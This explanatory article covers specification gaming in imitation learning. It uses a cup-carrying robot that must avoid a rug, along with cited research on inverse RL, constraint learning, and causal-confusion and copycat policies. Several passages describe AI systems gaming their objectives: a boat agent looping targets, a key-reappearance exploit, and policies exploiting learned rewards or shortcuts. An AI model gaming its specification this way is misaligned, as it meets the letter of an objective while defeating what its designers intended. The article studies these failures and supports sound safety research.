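# Specification Gaming in Imitation Learning: Demonstrations and the Rules They Leave Out

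## Learning from demonstrations and specification gaming

Imitation learning trains a system to behave like recorded examples of a task, called demonstrations, rather than to maximize a hand-written score. The examples may be logs of a person steering a robot, videos, or written answers. They show what people did but omit most of what the rules forbade, so a system can make good use of them and still break a rule that nobody thought to show it. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) trained an agent to maximize its score in an Atari game, using one recorded human game as a guide. The agent learned to make a key reappear, a trick absent from the recording. The AI company OpenAI attributed this to a flaw in the emulator, the software that runs the old game. Salimans and Chen more cautiously called it a feature of the game that they hadn't known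 about.

The key, if it was a flaw, is a small case of specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from the AI laboratory DeepMind, defined this as behaviour that meets "the literal specification of an objective" without bringing about the result its designers intended. For example, a student who copies a classmate's homework gets the marks without learning the material. Where the objective is a reward, people also call it reward hacking. The article uses "specification" broadly, to cover the choice of training environment as well as the reward. On that reading, a set of demonstrations is also a specification, and so is any objective that a program derives from one.

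They also conceded that no objective test separates a cheat from a clever solution. The Go program AlphaGo also found an unexpected way to meet its objective when it played a move that surprised human experts and proved pivotal. The difference depends on what the designers would have accepted, which they rarely write down in full.

### Demonstrations as a remedy

Researchers turned to demonstrations because rewards are hard to write. In 1998, Stuart Russell posed the problem of inferring a goal from observed behaviour, and two years later he and Andrew Ng gave algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 paper, *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used driving as its example. Almost any driver can demonstrate how to balance the many aims involved in driving, though few could state exactly how they weigh these aims against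 each other.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, suggested learning from demonstrations as a possible response to specification gaming. Clark and Amodei had trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets, and the boat circled a lagoon hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. They wrote that learning from demonstrations would let designers "avoid specifying a reward directly". Nearly everyone who plays the game tries to finish the course, so a system that copies people would try to finish it too. They listed this among several research directions and warned that the methods might have shortcomings of their own. The shortcomings they described, however, were those of a different proposal, carrying rewards over from similar games.

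Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers, wrote that learning from demonstrations "circumvents specification problems". The limit they named was that some tasks are too fast, too large or too dangerous for a person to demonstrate. But they added that no existing approach solves specification completely.

The argument works well for the boat, because human players finish the race in almost every game, which is what the designers wanted. It works less well for prohibitions. A person who obeys a prohibition does something else, and the recording shows only that other action, so the rule itself doesn't appear in the demonstration.

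### The basic methods

Suppose a robot has to carry a cup from a kitchen counter to a table across the room. A rug lies between them, and the owner does not want the robot on it. A person operates the robot by remote control for fifty demonstrations and steers it around the rug every time, but the recordings do not include the reason.

A *state* is the situation at one moment, meaning where the robot, the cup and the furniture are. An *action* is the next command to the motors. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state, and π(a|s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s. A *reward* is a number attached to each step, such as one point when the cup reaches the table. In reinforcement learning, the robot learns by trial and error, adjusting its policy to increase its total reward over the whole run.

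**Behavioural cloning** trains a policy on the recordings without using a reward. It adjusts the policy π to give high probability to the action a that the person took in each recorded state s. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as minimising the average of −log π(a|s) over the recorded state-action pairs. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a language model to reproduce example answers, is the same procedure applied to text.

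That average covers only recorded states. If the robot drifts towards the rug, where the person never took it, the policy still outputs an action, but the training data has no example to compare it with. A small error puts the robot in an unfamiliar state, where larger errors are likely, which is why Burnwal and colleagues call cloned policies "very fragile". More recordings reduce the problem, but somebody has to make them.

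**Inverse reinforcement learning** tries to infer the reason behind the behaviour. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, contrast "how" the expert solves a task with "why" the expert acts that way. The method searches for a reward under which the person's steering scores better than the alternatives, then trains a policy on that reward by ordinary reinforcement learning. The reward can still apply when the room differs from the one in the recordings. If someone moves the table, a point for delivering the cup still makes sense, whereas a memorised sequence of turns does not. However, many different rewards fit the same fifty recordings, and some of them attach no penalty to the rug.

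**Adversarial imitation** skips the separate search for a reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced its best-known form, and *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) breaks the procedure into a loop:

1. The robot acts with its current policy and stores what happened.
2. A second network, the discriminator, trains to tell the robot's steps from the person's. Its output D(s,a) is the probability that a step came from the person.
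3. The robot's policy trains by reinforcement learning on a reward for fooling the discriminator, commonly −ln(1 − D), and the loop starts again.

Ho and Ermon reversed the labels, marking the robot's steps as 1 and the person's as 0. Most current software uses the labels given here, according to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025). The idea predates the name. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* presents Abbeel and Ng's algorithm as much the same game. One program builds a classifier that separates the expert from every policy found so far, and another searches for a policy that the classifier labels as the expert.

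With a perfect discriminator, D is the person's share of all visits to a given state and action, counting the person and the robot together. The person never stood on the rug, so D is zero there, and so is the reward, −ln(1 − D). The robot therefore gets no penalty for crossing the rug and loses only the reward it could have collected elsewhere in the same time. Burnwal and colleagues give another common form, ln D − ln(1 − D), which falls to minus infinity on the rug and would keep any robot off it. It also falls to minus infinity on the bare floor behind the sofa, where the robot is allowed to go but the person happened never to. Both formulas treat the rug and that patch of floor alike, because the person visited neither.

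Ho and Ermon saw that a policy that exactly matched a finite set of recordings could never enter a state or take an action missing from them, "simply due to lack of data". They therefore relaxed the matching, and a robot needs some such relaxation to cope with new situations. But exact matching had also protected the rug, by accident, and relaxing it removes that protection.

**Learning from video** gives the robot even less information. Video is plentiful, and the person in it need not share the robot's body or motors. But McCarthy, Tan and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video* that it lacks action data, reward or goal labels, and information about the forces and touch that skilled handling depends on. Raw footage also doesn't separate the changes a person caused from those that would have happened anyway, and the person may be doing the task badly.

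An inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action that leads from one state to the next, can fill in the missing actions. *Learning from Incomplete Actions* (2026) handles recordings in which only some stretches have reliable action labels. It trains on the labels where they exist, and elsewhere requires the predicted actions to add up to the motion that the camera recorded. Intentions are harder to recover, because a video of someone walking round a rug looks the same whether the rug is forbidden, wet or merely out of the way.

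### The rule as a constraint

The owner's wish about the rug has a standard mathematical form, the constrained decision problem. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, add to the reward r a cost c, also counted at each step, and a limit ε on the total. Leaving aside a term that encourages some randomness in the policy, the problem is to

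maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ε.

Here E is the average over everything that might happen under the policy, t counts the steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. The goal is to get as much expected reward as possible while keeping expected cost at or below the limit. For the rug, c is 1 on every step that touches it and 0 otherwise.

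The constraint is hard when ε is zero, meaning the robot may never touch the rug, and soft when ε is above zero. Liu and colleagues point out that a soft constraint allows runs that violate it badly, provided they are rare enough to keep the average violation under the limit. That may be acceptable for a rug, but it would be a poor way to keep a robot away from a staircase.

If the owner only subtracts points for touching the rug, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. Suppose the penalty is three points a step and a crossing takes two steps. The robot stays off the rug until somebody offers ten points for quick delivery, and then a crossing that wins the bonus gains four points net. A constraint, however, holds no matter how much reward breaking it would bring. The constrained problem can be converted into an ordinary one with reward r − λc, but λ has to take whatever value makes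 the limit hold, and a larger delivery bonus requires a larger λ.

The permitted set is all the behaviour that respects the constraints. In the cup example, it includes going round the rug on the left, going round it on the right and going behind the sofa, each at many speeds. Fifty recordings cover only a small part of this set. An imitation learner is given neither r nor c, only recordings of someone who presumably respected both. The designer cannot always supply c by hand, because many real constraints change with the circumstances. Liu and colleagues give the example of merging on a highway, where the safe gap between cars depends on speed, congestion and the weather.

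### Three routes to a broken rule

The robot can end up on the rug for three quite different reasons.

**The rule never showed in the data.** Suppose all fifty recordings start at the left end of the counter, where the straight line to the table misses the rug. The person keeps off the rug without a detour, and someone who had never heard of the rule would have steered the same way. A policy that learned "head straight for the table" fits every recording, but it breaks the rule when the robot starts at the right end, where the straight line crosses the rug. Fifty more recordings from the left end would not help. This can happen without anyone being careless in the ordinary sense. Krakovna and colleagues observe that false assumptions in a specification are mostly "details that simply never occurred to the designer".

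This failure differs from the drift described earlier. A robot that wobbles onto the rug has copied badly. The robot at the right end of the counter has fully met its literal objective, which measured only agreement on recorded states, so its behavior, unlike the wobble, fits the definition of specification gaming.

Demonstrators may break a rule themselves, perhaps by driving the robot over the rug because they are in a hurry. The more closely the robot imitates them, the more reliably it will break the rule too. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis warn in general terms that learners pick up the errors of imperfect experts. Rudner and Toner describe a case outside robotics, in which Amazon built a tool to rate job applicants and trained it on the résumés of people it had already hired. The company wanted the tool to rate strong candidates highly, but the training measured resemblance to past hires,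 so the tool also picked up the gender imbalance in past hiring.

Further training with a reward can lead a policy away from the demonstrations it learned from. Suppose a cloned policy reliably goes round the rug, and is then trained to deliver faster. The recordings are now only a starting point, so the policy can learn to cut across the rug. Departing from the demonstrator is often the purpose of such training. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) recommends it as a way to find solutions that "the human demonstrator may not have considered". That is a real advantage, but it also lets the policy find routes the demonstrator would have avoided. Krakovna and colleagues add that a strong learning algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one would miss, so a reward that looked safe in one round of training can fail in the next even if nobody has changed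 it.

Specification gaming can occur in imitation learning even without a separate reward, such as a speed bonus. Inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial imitation both train a policy to maximise a learned reward. Where that reward is wrong, the policy can score highly by exploiting the error while its designers believe it is only imitating.

It matters which of these has happened, because the obvious fix, keeping the robot closer to the recordings, works only against the speed bonus. It doesn't help at the right end of the counter, where there are no recordings to follow, and if the person drove over the rug, it makes the robot keep doing the same. Real systems can also fail in more than one way at once. For example, if the person hurries across the rug in one of fifty recordings, a cloned policy will nearly always go around it, until a reward for speed makes the policy usually cross.

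## Why demonstrations do not settle what is forbidden

Demonstrations are positive examples, and the cup robot's recordings leave out both the forbidden rug and the permitted floor behind the sofa. An action can be missing for many reasons. It may be forbidden. It may be useless, since nothing the robot needs is behind the sofa, or allowed but slow, like a lap of the whole room on the way to the table. The person may not know that it is possible, as when the robot would fit under a bench that looks too low. The occasion for it may never have come up. No recording shows the robot stopping for a cat, because no cat walked in, but the owner would insist that it stop. Or the controls may not allow it. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) studies competent operators who demonstrate inefficient ways to reach the goal because their interface limits them. If a joystick moves the robot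 only forwards or sideways, the recordings will contain no diagonal movements, even though these are allowed.

### Two blanket rules

If a designer settles all these cases at once by treating everything unseen as allowed, the robot that starts at the right end of the counter drives straight across the rug. Falling down the staircase is also allowed, since no recording shows it.

Treating everything unseen as forbidden keeps the robot off both. But if somebody leaves a chair on the recorded path, the robot has to stop, because every way round it is new. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues proposed a method that assumes any unseen behaviour is unsafe and confines the learner to mixtures of the demonstrated runs. Its advantage is that nobody needs to know the expert's reward. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, call the approach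 elegant but object that a learner which only replays the expert may do very badly on a new task.

Methods meant to be less strict can also end up forbidding whatever the expert didn't do. Kim and colleagues describe constraint learning as a game between two programs. One searches for a policy that earns high reward, and the other searches for a constraint that this policy breaks more than the expert does. Policies in training usually include some randomness, so the learner eventually visits every state it can reach, while the expert does not. The second program can therefore distinguish the learner from the expert by forbidding every state the expert never visited, including the floor behind the sofa.

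Similarity to the recordings does not show what is forbidden either. The edge of the forbidden rug may be a few centimetres from the recorded path, while the permitted floor behind the sofa is several metres away.

### Gold's theorem

The problem is older than robot learning. In 1967 E. Mark Gold published a theorem about learning a language from example sentences, without being told which strings of words are not sentences. Johnson (2004) explains its logic in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*. In the theorem, a language is a set of sentences. The learner receives them one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed, and sees every sentence at least once. It guesses the language after each sentence, and succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes.

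Suppose a family of languages consists of an endless chain L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, each containing the one before plus something more, and a language L∞ that contains everything in all of them. No learner can succeed on the whole family, because an opponent can supply sentences from L₁ until the learner settles on L₁, then sentences from L₂ until it settles on L₂, and so on up the chain. If the learner keeps revising for ever, it never settles on L∞, although L∞ is the language it is receiving. If it jumps to L∞ while the opponent is still supplying, for example, L₅, the opponent can carry on with L₅ for ever, and no sentence will contradict the learner's guess, because L∞ contains every sentence in L₅.

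The same problem arises with areas of floor in place of sentences. Suppose the floor is endless, and the owner either lets the robot go anywhere or keeps it within some whole number of metres of the counter. A learner that always guesses the smallest area covering what it has seen will never conclude that the robot may go anywhere, even when that is the rule. But if a learner does conclude this and the limit is actually five metres, more demonstrations won't correct it, because every permitted run fits both rules.

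Johnson corrects several common misreadings of the theorem. It covers every possible learner, including one that infers from the continued absence of some kind of sentence that the language excludes it. It does not depend on any single language being complicated, or on the learner having a poor memory or no biases. Explicit negative data, meaning strings labelled as not belonging to the language, would help.

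The analogy with demonstrations is imperfect, and in one respect demonstrations are worse, because they may never show everything that is permitted. Gold's setting guarantees that every permitted example eventually appears. With that guarantee, a learner in a real room divided into finitely many patches could guess that only the patches it had seen were permitted, and it would eventually be right, since a finite room has no endless chain of ever-larger permitted areas. But demonstrators only do the task, and a thousand competent cup deliveries may never include the floor behind the sofa, even if it is permitted.

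In other respects the robot's task is easier. Gold required the learner to succeed exactly, whatever order the examples came in. Johnson argues that this makes the theorem a poor guide to how children learn, and compares it to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which proves that no accurate calculator can compute every arithmetic truth. Calculators still work, because the truths they miss do not come up in ordinary use. Likewise, a robot needs only to behave acceptably in ordinary rooms, not to identify the exact rule from evidence chosen by an opponent.

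Demonstrators also choose their actions for a purpose. In Gold's model, the order in which sentences arrive carries no information. But when a person drives five metres where four would have been enough, that choice is evidence about the four-metre route.

### The cheaper route not taken

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, built a method on this evidence. They assume that the designer knows what the demonstrator was trying to minimise (such as distance), how the robot can move, and where each task starts and ends. Let c(ξ) be the cost of a route ξ, and let ξ* be the demonstration, which they take to be the lowest-cost safe route. Any route that obeys the known limits and has c(ξ) < c(ξ*) must break an unknown limit, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it.

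From the right end of the counter, the straight line to the table is four metres long, but the person drives five metres to get round the rug, so something on the straight line must be off limits. From the left end, no route is shorter than the one the person takes, so the method cannot infer from it that anything is forbidden.

From a more efficient route, we can infer only that at least one of its points is forbidden. To narrow this down, Chou and colleagues divide the space into cells and mark each as safe (0) or forbidden (1). Every cell on a demonstration must be 0, and the marks along every inferred unsafe route must add up to at least 1. A solver then searches for maps that meet these conditions. Changing only one point of a demonstration gives more precise information, because if the altered route is more efficient, the new point must be the forbidden one.

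Their smallest example is a grid of five cells by five, in which a traveller can step to any neighbouring cell, diagonals included, and wants the shortest path. The forbidden region is a U shape. Each of the 25 cells may be safe or forbidden, so there are 2²⁵ possible maps at the outset, about 33.5 million. The number left falls as demonstrations come in:

| Demonstrations used | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
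| Maps left, using safe routes only | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Maps left, adding inferred unsafe routes | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

The figure of 256 is 2⁸, so the four demonstrations together cross 17 cells and leave eight open. The inferred unsafe routes then show that six of those eight are forbidden. At least one of the other two is also forbidden, so three maps remain possible, with either cell forbidden or both. No further task can distinguish these maps, because no start and goal have a route that is shorter than the safe one and passes through only one of the two cells.

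This remaining uncertainty does little harm if the robot only seeks shortest paths. Even if it wrongly believes that one of the two cells is safe, cutting through that cell wouldn't shorten its path. The mistake matters when someone asks the robot to put a box in that cell.

This kind of inference also cannot show that an unvisited cell is safe. Each route inferred to be unsafe implies that at least one of its cells is forbidden, and a map that forbids every unvisited cell always meets that condition. That map is therefore one of the three that survive, even though the evidence can refute the rule that everything unseen is allowed. We learn that a cell is safe only when a demonstration passes through it.

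Even with unlimited demonstrations, a learner can be certain only about states a short way into the forbidden region. Chou and colleagues prove that if the robot moves at most a distance Δx in one step, the only states anyone can learn to be forbidden with certainty lie within Δx of the region's boundary. An unsafe route shows that a particular point is forbidden only if all the other points on the route are known to be safe. The points just before and after it are then safe, and each is at most one step away, so the forbidden point must be within Δx of the boundary. If the robot moves at most ten centimetres a step, no one can be certain that points more than ten centimetres inside the rug are forbidden. For continuous motion, only points on the boundary itself can be learned with certainty.

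A complete shell would keep the robot out of the region, since the robot could not enter without first landing in the shell. A robot that takes longer steps might still pass over it. The shell is also often incomplete. When the cost is path length, straight stretches of a demonstration give no information, because no path is shorter than a straight line. In the experiments, the region known for certain to be forbidden was much smaller than the true one, with gaps along its long straight edges.

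The method correctly handles only some of the reasons an action may be missing from a demonstration. A useless or wasteful detour is no more efficient than the demonstration, so the method doesn't treat it as forbidden. But if the robot would fit under the bench and the person didn't know, the route under the bench is more efficient, and the method treats it as forbidden. It makes the same mistake with the joystick's missing diagonals, unless the designer lists the joystick's limits among the known constraints.

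Careless demonstrators weaken the inference too. Suppose the person's route may be up to 25 per cent longer than the best safe one. A five-metre detour then shows only that routes shorter than 5/1.25, or four metres, are forbidden, so it no longer rules out the four-metre line across the rug. Chou and colleagues tried a probabilistic version on people steering a car round a box in a driving simulator. They counted routes below 90 per cent of the person's cost as certainly unsafe, and gave those between 90 and 100 per cent a probability of being unsafe that fell to zero. The resulting map had the largest error of any of their experiments.

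### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

All of this requires the designer to know what the demonstrator wanted. Chou and colleagues assumed a known cost function because, if a rule is treated as another penalty in the reward, the designer can't tell whether the demonstrator was avoiding that penalty or pursuing something else they valued.

Inverse reinforcement learning has to work without that knowledge. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* identified the trouble at the start and called it degeneracy: a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains the exact condition. Label the person's choice in every state a₁. With finitely many states, that choice is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

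(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward of each state, P_a holds the probabilities of moving between states under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state if the person carries on as usual from there. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, the person's action leads to states with at least as high an average value as any other action would. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the condition, because all behaviour is then equally good.

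Ng and Russell added two tie-breakers. They preferred rewards under which the person's action beats the next best by a wide margin, and rewards that are small and mostly zero. These tie-breakers exclude the all-zero answer, but they are preferences about rewards, not evidence about the person. Preferring zeros may even favor the wrong reward, because recordings from the left end of the counter can be explained without a penalty on the rug.

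More data does not remove the ambiguity. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) identified exactly what remains ambiguous after infinitely many recordings. If the demonstrator is perfect, the reward in states they never visit can be almost anything, provided that going there does not become worthwhile. A learned reward could therefore give the robot a high reward for sitting on the rug, as long as it also gave a large enough penalty for driving on to it.

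Imperfect demonstrators reveal more if their mistakes follow the right pattern. Suppose people choose each action with a probability that rises exponentially with how good they think it is. They then try everything occasionally, and the rarity of each mistake shows how bad they think it is. Even then, the reward can change in two ways without changing their behavior. The first is *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. This adds a bonus on entering a state and removes it on leaving, so the ranking of actions stays the same. The second is to shift reward among an action's possible outcomes while keeping the action's average reward fixed.

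Both are harmless if the robot stays in the room where the recordings were made and only needs an optimal policy, but they may not be if the room changes. Suppose the recorded floor has good grip, so a robot driving forward beside the rug never slips onto it. The reward for slipping could then have any value and the recordings would be the same. On a wet floor the robot does slip, and it acts on that arbitrary value. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an action has different effects in the two environments, then for any average value, some reward that fits all the data gives the action that value in the new environment. The proof requires rewards that depend on where an action leads, as a reward for keeping off rugs might well do.

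The robot still has to act on some reward. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts existing methods by how they choose one. Some use any reward that fits, with no guarantee that it is the right one. Others plan for the worst reward that fits, which can be too cautious and is hard to compute, and others average over the candidates. Averaging needs weights, and weighting every reward between −1 and 1 equally favours certain behaviours before any data is considered, because some policies are optimal for a larger share of those rewards than others. Lazzati and Metelli correct the weights so that no policy is favoured at the start. This removes the bias but adds no information about the rug. Somebody else still has to write down any new constraint and supply it to their method as an input.

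### Telling a preference from a mistake

Suppose the person drives over the rug in one recording. Either driving over the rug is allowed or the person made a mistake. Deciding which requires a judgement about how competent the person is, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to make that judgement.

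One model splits a person into a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and bias. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, even if it is only the trivial planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. The policy alone therefore cannot rule out any reward, and observing the person in more tasks does not necessarily help.

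Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle which one is right. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and find that useless explanations are among the simplest. In one, the person wants nothing and behaves as they do regardless, and in another, they want exactly to perform each action they perform. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same length, in which the reward and the planner are both reversed. The person who steers round the rug could want to keep it clean and be good at it, or want to dirty it and fail every time.

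These results hold for any reasonable programming language, in which operations like reversing a sign are short. The further claim, that the sensible explanation is longer than the useless ones, is a conjecture. The argument for it is that a sensible explanation has to quantify every human bias. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can change what they will pay for goods, and the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine.

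The theorem makes the problem look worse than it is in everyday life, where people infer each other's aims and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to mean that people share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational that don't come from observation. Even a fairly weak assumption, such as that people tend to get what they want more often than its opposite, rules out the mirror image. But it doesn't settle whether one trip over the rug was a lapse, which may be the question that matters for a prohibition.

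### How far assumptions and varied tasks help

Behaving safely is easier than identifying the rule. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents an algorithm guaranteed to perform nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's unknown reward, even if it never recovers that reward. The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features the designer has listed. If the owner cares about "on the rug" and the designer has not listed it, the guarantee no longer holds.

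Kim and colleagues prove something similar for constraints. If the reward is known and the true constraint belongs to the family their program searches, the learned policy earns at least as much reward as the expert and breaks the true constraint no more than the expert does, up to an error that shrinks with training. Their condition for identifying the constraint itself is much harder to meet. It requires as many distinct optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, none of them a mixture of the others, and the constraint must reduce the reward each of them can earn. With 25 cells and eight moves in each, that means 200 experts. They call exact recovery of the constraint a "red herring" on realistic problems.

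That is fair as long as the robot keeps to the task it has seen. The guarantee does not hold under a new reward, such as a bonus for speed, so the choice among the remaining constraints matters again.

Demonstrations of varied tasks help show what is forbidden. A kitchen robot should not break plates whether it is serving a meal or clearing up, so Kim and colleagues look for one constraint that explains the experts' behaviour across tasks with different rewards. When a new task takes the expert somewhere new, it shows that the place is allowed. One errand to fetch a ball from behind the sofa shows that the floor there is allowed, which no number of cup deliveries could show. Skalse and colleagues likewise expect data from several environments to reduce ambiguity about rewards. But the tasks have to vary in ways that bear on the rule, and errands that never give anyone a reason to cross the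 rug leave it as unclear as before whether crossing it is forbidden.

Prior knowledge can be more useful than data. Chou and colleagues recovered one U-shaped region without error by preferring maps in which neighbouring cells match, but a map chosen this way is not guaranteed to leave every safe cell unforbidden. In another experiment, a robot had to avoid slopes above a certain steepness. One demonstration was enough to find the exact limit because the designers had already told the program that steepness mattered, leaving only one number to find. Somebody who knows that the owner's rule concerns floor coverings is in a similar position, but most of the difficulty is in finding out what the rule concerns.

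A robot can also gather evidence itself. *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) deals with physical constraints, such as whether a part slides or turns on a hinge. A single recorded motion may fit both, so the robot chooses the pushes that best tell them apart. A hinge resists a wrong push, but nothing physical stops a robot from driving onto a forbidden rug, so testing the rule that way would break it.

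Asking the demonstrator avoids that. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) notes that existing methods may need many demonstrations, and its method instead selects those that would be most informative about the constraint. In the cup room, that would mean asking for a delivery from the right end of the counter.

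## Policies that copy the demonstrations by a shortcut

A cloned policy can do well on every recording its designers have without having learned the demonstrator's reason for acting. The cloning loss for one recorded step is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the demonstrator's action. The loss is about 0.01 when p is 0.99 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Designers usually keep some recordings out of training and check the loss on those too, in case the network has only memorised the rest.

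The loss doesn't depend on why the person acted. If a driver brakes for a pedestrian, the network gets the same low loss by responding to the pedestrian or to anything else that appears in the picture at the same moments. The held-out recordings don't expose the difference because they contain the same coincidences.

### How small errors grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a cloned policy's errors can compound once it leaves the recorded states, so that the bound on the harm grows with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the full statement. Let T be the number of steps, and let ε be the chance that the policy's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits. Suppose each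 step costs between 0 and 1, and write J for the expected total cost of a run. Then

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The probability that the policy makes a mistake during a run of T steps is at most Tε. After its first mistake, the policy may be in states the expert never visited, where the error rate ε no longer applies and every remaining step could add the maximum loss of 1. The expected extra loss is therefore at most T × Tε, or T²ε. If ε is 0.001, this bound is 10 for a task of 100 steps and 40 for a task of 200.

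This is a worst case, though some problems reach it. Ross and colleagues also prove a bound of uTε, which grows only linearly with T if u stays small. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards, and ε is the error rate on the states the policy itself reaches. Designers can reduce that error rate by having the expert label those states or, in driving, by adding synthetic mistakes to the training data.

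Cloning can also avoid the quadratic growth without new data of this kind. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed the loss −ln p for an expert who always acts the same way in the same state. They assumed that the network could represent the expert exactly and used the same policy at every step. Under these assumptions, the bound on the shortfall grows in proportion to T for a given number of demonstrations, because more demonstrations reduce the chance of departing from the expert anywhere in a run, however long the run is.

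Continuous actions, such as motor commands, can make errors much worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, error grows exponentially with the length of the task, even when the system is stable and the expert acts smoothly. But when Foster and colleagues tested a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, the shortfall, adjusted for task length, did not grow as the task got longer.

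### The brake light on the dashboard

In all these results, the trouble starts when the policy picks a wrong action, but a policy can also pick the right action for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One gets images of the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other gets the same images with the dashboard covered. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the first network can reach a low loss by braking only when the light is on. On the road, however, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so the car does not stop for a pedestrian. The second network drives better even though it has less information.

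To test this, de Haan and colleagues gave one set of policies the expert's previous action as an extra input and compared them with a second set that had the same networks and demonstrations but not that input. They used two simulated control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and three Atari games, in which they printed the previous action on the screen as a small number. Both sets reached almost no error on held-out recordings, but the policies with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never matched them. In Pong, the policies with the extra input had lower loss on held-out recordings but scored worse when they played.

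De Haan and colleagues also reproduced Dequan Wang and colleagues' driving results from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that was given the car's past positions predicted held-out recordings better than one that wasn't (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But when it drove, it covered little more than half the distance the other policy did and averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38.

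The bad input was hard to find from the recordings alone. In MountainCar, the previous action carried 0.654 bits of information about the expert's next action, while the two inputs that the expert actually used carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits. Once the previous state and action were known, all three carried almost no further information, so a standard statistical test for causes would have rejected the two real causes too.

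De Haan and colleagues proposed experimenting to find which inputs the policy should use. With n inputs, there are 2ⁿ possible subsets. They trained a single network on random subsets, hiding the other inputs each time, so that it could act using any subset. They then compared subsets either by running the policy and recording its total reward, or by asking the expert what to do in states where the resulting actions differed most. For images, they first had to compress each frame into a few dozen numbers, ideally with each number describing a separate feature.

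Running the policy closed most of the gap on MountainCar and Hopper within tens of attempts and identified the correct inputs. Asking the expert helped on those two tasks but not on the Atari games. The method also depends on separating the features properly. In MountainCar, where scores closer to zero are better, 20 expert queries gave a score of −140 with separated features and −165 when each input mixed several features together.

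Both versions need evidence from outside the demonstrations, and the more successful one needs the true reward, which imitation was supposed to make unnecessary. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a later method that needs neither the expert nor a reward, but the designer must be able to choose each run's starting state.

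### The copycat problem

A policy can take this shortcut without a brake light if it can work out its previous action from what it sees. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car waiting at a red light. The policy sees the last few camera frames, which show whether the car has been moving. If the driver moves off once in a 100-frame recording, a policy that repeats its previous action matches the driver on 99 frames, but it never moves off when it controls the car itself.

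Wen and colleagues looked for this shortcut in six simulated robots, using policies that saw the current and previous positions of the joints. For each robot, they trained a small network to predict the next action from the previous nine. A copycat policy's actions should be easier to predict than the expert's, and this held for all six robots. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the mean squared error was 0.0086 for the expert's actions and 0.0011 for the clone's. Some clones trained on a running robot never started to move.

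One method is to train a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, while training the policy to make that network fail. Good driving often does repeat the previous action, so the method removes only the information about that action that doesn't help predict the next one. It also adds a penalty on the total information the policy keeps. In tests, reward on the Hopper task rose from 293 to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert, but a simulated humanoid improved only from 565 to 671, compared with the expert's 4,963.

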